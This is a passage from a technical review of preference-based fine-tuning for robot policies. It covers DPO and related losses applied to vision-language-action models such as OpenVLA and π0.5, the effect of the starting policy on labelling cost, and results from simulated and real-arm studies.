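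The last row is only a partial test of the prior. The policy trained from scratch had the same demonstrations and scores as the others, so it lacked only the separate imitation stage. The imitation policy itself had no broad pretraining and learned from a few hundred strokes at most. Its success rate on potatoes rose from 10% with 40 strokes to 60% with 100 and 80% with 200. The study shows that fine-tuning benefits from a competent starting policy, and that a few hours of demonstrations may be enough to produce one for a narrow task.

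### How a poor starting policy multiplies the work

All the policies in these hardware studies had learned to imitate people before they received feedback, and most could already do the task some of the time. This makes it hard to see how strongly the labelling work depends on the starting policy. The table estimates how long it would take to collect 20 pairs with exactly one good attempt, the number of rankings that RAPL used. It assumes 2.4 minutes per comparison and calculates the share of such pairs among random pairs as in the first section.

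| Chance of a good attempt | Pairs with exactly one good attempt | Time to collect 20 such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 1.9 hours |
| 5% | 9.5% | 8.4 hours |
| 1% | 2% | 40 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 400 hours |

At a success rate of 30%, about where RAPL's policies started, the work is tolerable. At 0.1%, a single task would take one person ten weeks of full-time work, even though each comparison takes no longer. The real figures would be lower if raters could learn to reward partial progress, as they did with the simulated objects, or if someone demonstrated the task a few more times.

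The difficulty of collecting comparisons on a robot is therefore a real obstacle, but its size depends partly on the starting policy. A good starting policy saves hours of robot time as well as labels, which makes pretraining more valuable on a physical arm than in a simulator. The evidence from Torne and colleagues suggests that the content of the labels matters too, since collecting several times as many overall judgements from raters brought almost no improvement. No hardware study here varied the starting policy and the number of labels separately, so the relative size of their effects on a real arm is still unknown.

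## Direct preference optimization on pretrained robot policies

Vision-language-action models let researchers test whether an already competent robot policy responds to preference comparisons as a language model does. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, was pretrained on images, text and a large collection of robot demonstrations. Several groups have since tuned OpenVLA and similar policies with DPO or a related method. DPO is attractive for robots because it can learn from recorded attempts.

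### From one reply to a whole attempt

For a robot, the response whose probability DPO needs is a whole trajectory, and that probability depends on the world as well as on the policy. If sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ the action, the probability that policy π produces trajectory y is

π(y) = P(s₁) × product over t of [π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)].

Here P(s₁) is the chance of that starting arrangement, and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the chance that the action leads to the next situation. Nobody can write down these chances for a wet cup in a gripper. But they are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel when π(y) is divided by π₀(y):

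log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = sum over t of log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ)).

Researchers can therefore compute the DPO loss from recordings alone, without knowing any physics.

The cancellation does not remove luck from the labels, though. For the best penalized policy, β times this sum equals

(total reward of y) − V(s₁) − (luck in y).

V(s) is the total reward expected from situation s under that policy, minus the KL penalty. Luck is how much better than expected things turned out after each action, summed over all actions. In text, luck is zero and both replies start from the same prompt, so V(s₁) cancels and only the difference in reward remains. The DPO loss treats robot attempts as if these conditions still held, so it rewards luck and easy starts as well as skill.

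Suppose a careful approach to a grasp succeeds 60% of the time and a hasty one 40%. If a rater compares one attempt of each kind and exactly one succeeds, the label favours the hasty approach 31% of the time. This noise averages out over hundreds of pairs, but not reliably over twenty.

One label also covers every action in an attempt, and a 30-second attempt at ten actions a second has 300 of them. With β at 1, the predicted probability that the preferred attempt is better reaches 99% once the two sums differ by 4.6. The policy can produce that difference by raising the probability of every action in the preferred attempt by less than 1% and lowering the probability of every action in the other attempt by as much. Perhaps only two or three movements decided the outcome, but the loss also lowers the probability of the good movements in the losing attempt.

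In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) dealt with the problem of luck by changing the assumption about raters. RLHF usually assumes that raters add up the reward in each clip. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, all clips that fall short have the same total, though a real rater would prefer one that moves towards the goal to one that moves away. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that raters judge how close each action came to the best one available, a quantity called the optimal advantage. The sum of the optimal advantages over an attempt equals the total reward minus V(s₁) and minus luck, and this sum is what the policy should learn from.

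In their setting the optimal advantage of an action is α log π(a | s), where π is the best policy and α is a constant. Leaving aside a small discount for later steps, this gives

P(rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(α × sum over y⁺ of log π(a | s) − α × sum over y⁻ of log π(a | s)).

Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO is the special case of this method in which each clip contains one action and both clips start from the same situation. The method depends on raters judging skill rather than results. This is plausible when a rater watches short clips, but less so when the rater sees only whether the cup ended up on the shelf.

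### A substitute for the missing probability

The probability of an action is easy to compute for OpenVLA because the model divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins and predicts the bins as tokens, as a language model predicts words. But neighbouring bins are separate tokens even though they represent nearly the same movement, so putting probability on a nearby bin lowers the probability of the correct one as much as putting it on a distant bin.

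Diffusion and flow policies produce a chunk, a short sequence of movements, by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. This represents smooth movements well, but the probability of a particular chunk depends on how every refinement step stretches or squeezes the space of possible movements, and calculating that is too slow for training. DPO on these policies therefore needs a stand-in for the probability. Amin and colleagues avoided this calculation in π∗0.6 by including the quality of an action in the policy's input.

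The usual stand-in is the policy's own training error. To train a flow policy, researchers take a recorded chunk x₁ and some random noise x₀ and mix them:

xₜ = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁.

The network sees the mixture and predicts the direction from the noise to the chunk, for which the right answer is x₁ − x₀. Let E(y) be its average squared error on chunk y over several values of t. A policy that tends to produce a chunk should be good at recovering it from noise, so −E(y) takes the place of log π(y). If E₀ is the reference policy's error, the DPO loss becomes

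−log σ( β × [E₀(y⁺) − E(y⁺)] − β × [E₀(y⁻) − E(y⁻)] ).

The loss falls when the policy recovers the preferred action chunk better than the reference policy does, or recovers the rejected chunk worse. Diffusion policies use the same idea, except that the network predicts the noise.

*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) measures the error at four values of t and uses it as a substitute for the true probability. Liu notes that the error is theoretically linked to a bound on that probability through a weighting factor, but he drops the factor and relies on β to absorb it, so the substitute is only roughly a probability. When a real policy makes one chunk less likely, other chunks must become more likely. The error on a rejected chunk can grow without any such compensation, so the loss can keep falling while the policy gets no better. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept an ordinary imitation loss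 on expert actions alongside the DPO loss, and tests showed that this improved task success.

### Policies that succeed half the time

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six Meta-World tasks, using a procedure based on language-model training. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time, and recorded 2,500 attempts. A stronger policy, trained to succeed every time, supplied synthetic labels comparing 64-step clips. A new policy learned first to copy the recordings and then from the comparisons. With a success rate of about 50%, about half of random pairs of attempts contain exactly one success, the highest share possible.

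Contrastive Preference Learning beat earlier methods, including supervised fine-tuning on the preferred clips, on five of the six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison and the policies received positions instead of images. PPO with a KL penalty, the method behind InstructGPT, did not consistently do better, even though it collected 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator, about 25 times as much data as the smallest set used for Contrastive Preference Learning. PPO was also very sensitive to the size of the KL penalty. When the policies received camera images, again with one comparison per clip, Contrastive Preference Learning only matched a method that learned a reward model first.

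These results show that a policy with good coverage can learn from comparisons without further practice. They are weaker evidence about human labels, because a near-perfect policy made the labels using the same advantage that the method assumes. The tests also used the same tasks as the recordings.

A smaller experiment used human comparisons of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 comparisons for some sets of recordings and 500 for others. These were too few to train on directly, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict the raters' choices and used it to label many more pairs. The scores below are on a scale where an expert policy gets about 100.

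| Robot and recordings | Human comparisons | Contrastive Preference Learning | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Transformer reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert attempts | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Hopper, including expert attempts | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Walker, from a policy still learning | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
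| Hopper, from a policy still learning | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

Every method did better with 100 comparisons on recordings that included expert attempts than with 500 on recordings that did not. The content of the recordings mattered more than the number of labels, as the coverage explanation predicts. The low score for Walker may have another cause. One person labelled that set using rules planned in advance, so the labels may not reflect skill in the way the method assumes.

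Training the policy to copy the recordings before it learned from comparisons gave it a prior, which helped on some Meta-World tasks and hurt on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the prior helps when unfamiliar actions are dangerous. The prior came from the same mediocre attempts as the comparisons, so it added no knowledge that the comparisons lacked.

### Takeovers and demonstrations as preferences

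GRAPE, which Zijian Zhang and others introduced in 2024, tunes vision-language-action models on whole attempts, successful and failed. Xia, Yang and colleagues argue in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (2025) that its need for paired attempts under the same conditions makes it impractical in the real world. Chen, Jian and colleagues add in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that it requires new rollouts and an expert-defined ranking. GRAPE therefore still requires most of the data collection that RLHF does, although it drops the separate reward model.

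Xia and colleagues trained without preference pairs. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 expert demonstrations for four simulated tasks, then collected 50 attempts per task in which a person watched the robot and took over when it got into trouble. They labeled the person's corrections desirable and the ten actions before each takeover undesirable. The labels therefore apply to particular moments rather than to a whole attempt.

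The training method adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each example. It raises the probability of good actions relative to the reference policy and lowers that of bad ones. To deal with neighbouring bins, it gives more weight to good actions that are far from what the policy does and to bad actions that are close to it. After each round of takeovers, the latest policy becomes the new reference. This is similar to the resets that Huang and colleagues proposed for language models.

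The starting policy succeeded in 44% to 46% of attempts on three of the tasks. Xia and colleagues report a steady improvement over imitating the same corrections and over other preference methods, and that the policy stayed robust under disturbances it had not trained on. People supplied all the feedback, but none of it was a comparison. As with π∗0.6, the corrections also added new behaviour, so part of the improvement did not come from selecting among behaviours the policy already had.

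Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, tested preference losses on real arms folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. Each garment could be folded in three ways. They treated each way in turn as the preferred one, with 60 human demonstrations of it as winners and 60 of a second way as losers. They trained the reference policy on 100 demonstrations of the third way. They compared DPO with KTO, with relative preference optimization (RPO), which gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike, and with RKO, their own combination of KTO and RPO. The baseline was a diffusion policy trained only on the 60 winners. A run scored 1 if every pick and place was correct. The table averages the three ways of folding each garment.

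| Training method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the winners only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Plain DPO did no better than imitation. RKO beat imitation in all nine settings, but each setting had only ten runs and the scores varied widely. A Bayesian test put the probability that RKO was really better at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves. Plain DPO may have struggled because it arbitrarily paired winners with losers from different starting arrangements, so the V(s₁) terms did not cancel. KTO needs no pairs, and RPO favours pairs that start from similar scenes.

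The experiment is weak evidence about whether preference training can select among behaviors a policy has already learned, because the reference policy's training data didn't include the preferred way of folding the garment. The policy had to learn it from the 60 winning demonstrations. The preference methods also had 60 losing demonstrations and started from a policy already trained on the same garment, while the baseline had neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference loss. When the researchers used only 20 winning demonstrations on the trousers task, RKO performed worst of all the methods.

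### Pairs that nobody judged

Most of the recent DPO experiments on vision-language-action models use no human judgements. Chen and colleagues noticed that OpenVLA's actions sometimes depend too little on the camera image. When they distorted the image, the predicted actions changed less in failed attempts than in successful ones. Their method, VISTA, marks the current image with the paths that objects are about to take and trains the policy to prefer the action chunk that matches those paths. The rejected chunk comes from another recording in the same training batch. A last stage transfers what the policy has learned to ordinary instructions, without the drawn paths.

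VISTA improved performance only slightly on two simulated benchmarks. It raised OpenVLA's average success rate by 3.15% on LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop tasks. On CALVIN, which tests a policy in a fourth environment after training it in three, it raised a related model's average number of completed tasks from 3.87 to 4.02. An action taken from a different scene is usually obviously wrong, so training on these pairs teaches the policy to look at the image, but not which of two sensible movements a person would prefer.

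Liu made about 200 pairs for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks by sampling from the starting policy and adding random noise to the actions. He then applied DPO to OpenVLA and, with the substitute described earlier, to π0.5. He mainly compares two ways of adjusting a small share of the weights, but he also compares the tuned policies with the starting ones. The table gives average success rates over the four groups, in percent.

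| Policy | Published result before tuning | Liu's own run before tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 62.8 | 73.2 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Liu reports that π0.5 gained 1.15 points over the published figures, but it gained nothing over his own baseline run in any of the four groups. It already succeeded so often that it had little room to improve. OpenVLA gained 10.4 points over his baseline, but only because that baseline was well below the published result, which the tuned policy still did not reach. He attributes the low baseline to a setting that makes the policy choose its actions more randomly. Training against noisy actions may mainly have undone that randomness.

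Zhu and colleagues had more success with pairs that reflect a mistake the robot actually makes. Many robots keep moving while the network calculates the next chunk, so the scene has changed by the time the chunk is ready. For each moment in a recording, the researchers had a frozen reference policy produce one chunk from the current image and another from a slightly later image. They then used DPO to train the policy to prefer the second chunk while seeing only the current image. On LIBERO, this raised the success rate of GR00T N1.7, a flow-based model, from 74.2% to 85.8%, averaged over four delay lengths. On Kinetix, a set of fast-moving control tasks, a smaller policy that already allowed for delay improved from 86.8% to 89.2%.

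They also trained GR00T by supervised learning on the preferred chunks alone. DPO did better than this by 2.85 points on average and by 7.35 at the longest delay, but worse at the shortest. About three quarters of the total gain therefore came from better targets, and the rest from the contrast with rejected chunks. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a preference loss adds to imitation on a pretrained robot policy, and the gain was modest.

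Synthetic pairs need no human raters, so neither a shortage of labels nor poor camera angles can explain the small gains of VISTA or the lack of any gain for π0.5. But such pairs are weak evidence about human preferences, because a researcher decided in advance what counted as better and often chose a loser that the policy would rarely have produced. Making an already rare action less likely has little effect on the policy's behavior. Of the DPO experiments on robot arms described so far, only the one with RAPL used a person's rankings of the policy's own attempts, and its gain was larger.

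General vision-language models have so far been unreliable at labelling data that differ only in fine details of movement. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an off-the-shelf model recognised which of two styles a demonstration showed in 51.8% of cases, barely above chance.

### Able to do the task, but mostly in one way

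A policy can be very good at a task and still cover few of the ways to do it. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. It added preferences to LIBERO tasks, such as keeping away from an object (motion), holding a mug by its handle (skill), or using a coaster because the user likes to protect the table (user profile). Each attempt received a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and failing the task counted as 0. The table shows results for π0.5, in percent.

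| Type of preference | Task success before tuning | Satisfaction before tuning | Satisfaction after demonstrations | Satisfaction in unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5 | 24.4 | 85.4 | 43.4 |
| Skill | 100 | 25.0 | 76.7 | 26.9 |
| User profile | 19.1 | 19.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |

For motion and skill, satisfaction before tuning was exactly a quarter of the success rate, as it would be if every successful attempt scored ¼. This suggests that the policy almost never fully did what the instruction asked. If so, it had almost no coverage of the preferred behaviour, despite almost complete coverage of the task. The test is not conclusive, because the policy might occasionally produce the preferred behaviour if researchers sampled from it many times with more randomness.

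Li and colleagues taught the preferences with demonstrations rather than comparisons. Satisfaction rose to about 82% overall, but was only 28% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in unfamiliar layouts. Fine-tuning could also damage the policy's existing abilities. After training on ordinary LIBERO tasks and then on preferences, the policy completed only 52% of tasks that came with no preference, compared with 91% when the two kinds of training data were mixed. Mixing in pretraining text protected InstructGPT in a similar way. The benchmark is entirely simulated, and a program generated the demonstrations from a library of recorded skills, so real users' preferences may be harder or easier to learn.

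Hong and colleagues also found that a policy can easily lose its ability to follow preferences. They first trained a policy on tasks whose demonstrations had labels such as "grasp low" or "grasp high". On two new simulated tasks, it followed the requested style 80% and 88% of the time, although it often failed the task itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations of the new tasks that mixed both styles without labels reduced these rates to 52% and 50%, about what guessing would give.

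Hong and colleagues trained the model to recognise styles as well as perform them, then had it label the new demonstrations. It labelled 96.4% of them correctly. In simulation, across five kinds of preference, 83.8% of attempts followed the request, compared with 59.4% after fine-tuning without labels. On a real arm, the number rose from 21 to 37 out of 40 attempts, in tasks that included hitting a billiard ball directly or off a cushion. They note that the method cannot produce a style that is absent from the data.

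This limit probably matters more for robots than for language models. Language models learn from text that explains the same thing in many ways, but Hong and colleagues note that robot demonstrations usually show one way to complete a task. Current vision-language-action models therefore seem to produce enough variety for raters to pick a successful attempt from among failures, as RAPL's users did, but often too little for them to pick an unusual way of succeeding. People have to demonstrate that way first, and those demonstrations already teach the policy much of what preference fine-tuning would.

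### A driving policy tuned to individual drivers

Driving should be a better test, because ordinary drivers produce far more recorded behaviour, in more styles, than robot operators do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, tuned a vision-language-action model to drive like particular people, but its prior came from PDM-Lite, an automated expert with direct access to the simulator's data, rather than from human driving. The researchers then recorded 30 people driving through 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator and used the recordings to learn a representation of each driver's habits.

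Fine-tuning kept the original planner and trained a small addition that adjusts its speed and steering. For each scene, the model sampled several adjustments. Group relative policy optimization then raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. One score measured how closely the car's action matched the chosen driver's. Another combined safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model helped set the weights for these according to the passenger's instruction, so that "I'm late for work" could favour speed.

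Wang and colleagues report that the car adapted better to requests for a particular style while remaining safe, and that participants in a user study could recognise individual drivers' styles in its behaviour. The planner already drove competently and the adjustments were small, so this resembles choosing among similar behaviours. But the scores came from formulas and recorded actions, not from people comparing two drives, so the experiment does not show how a planner pretrained on human driving would respond to human comparisons.
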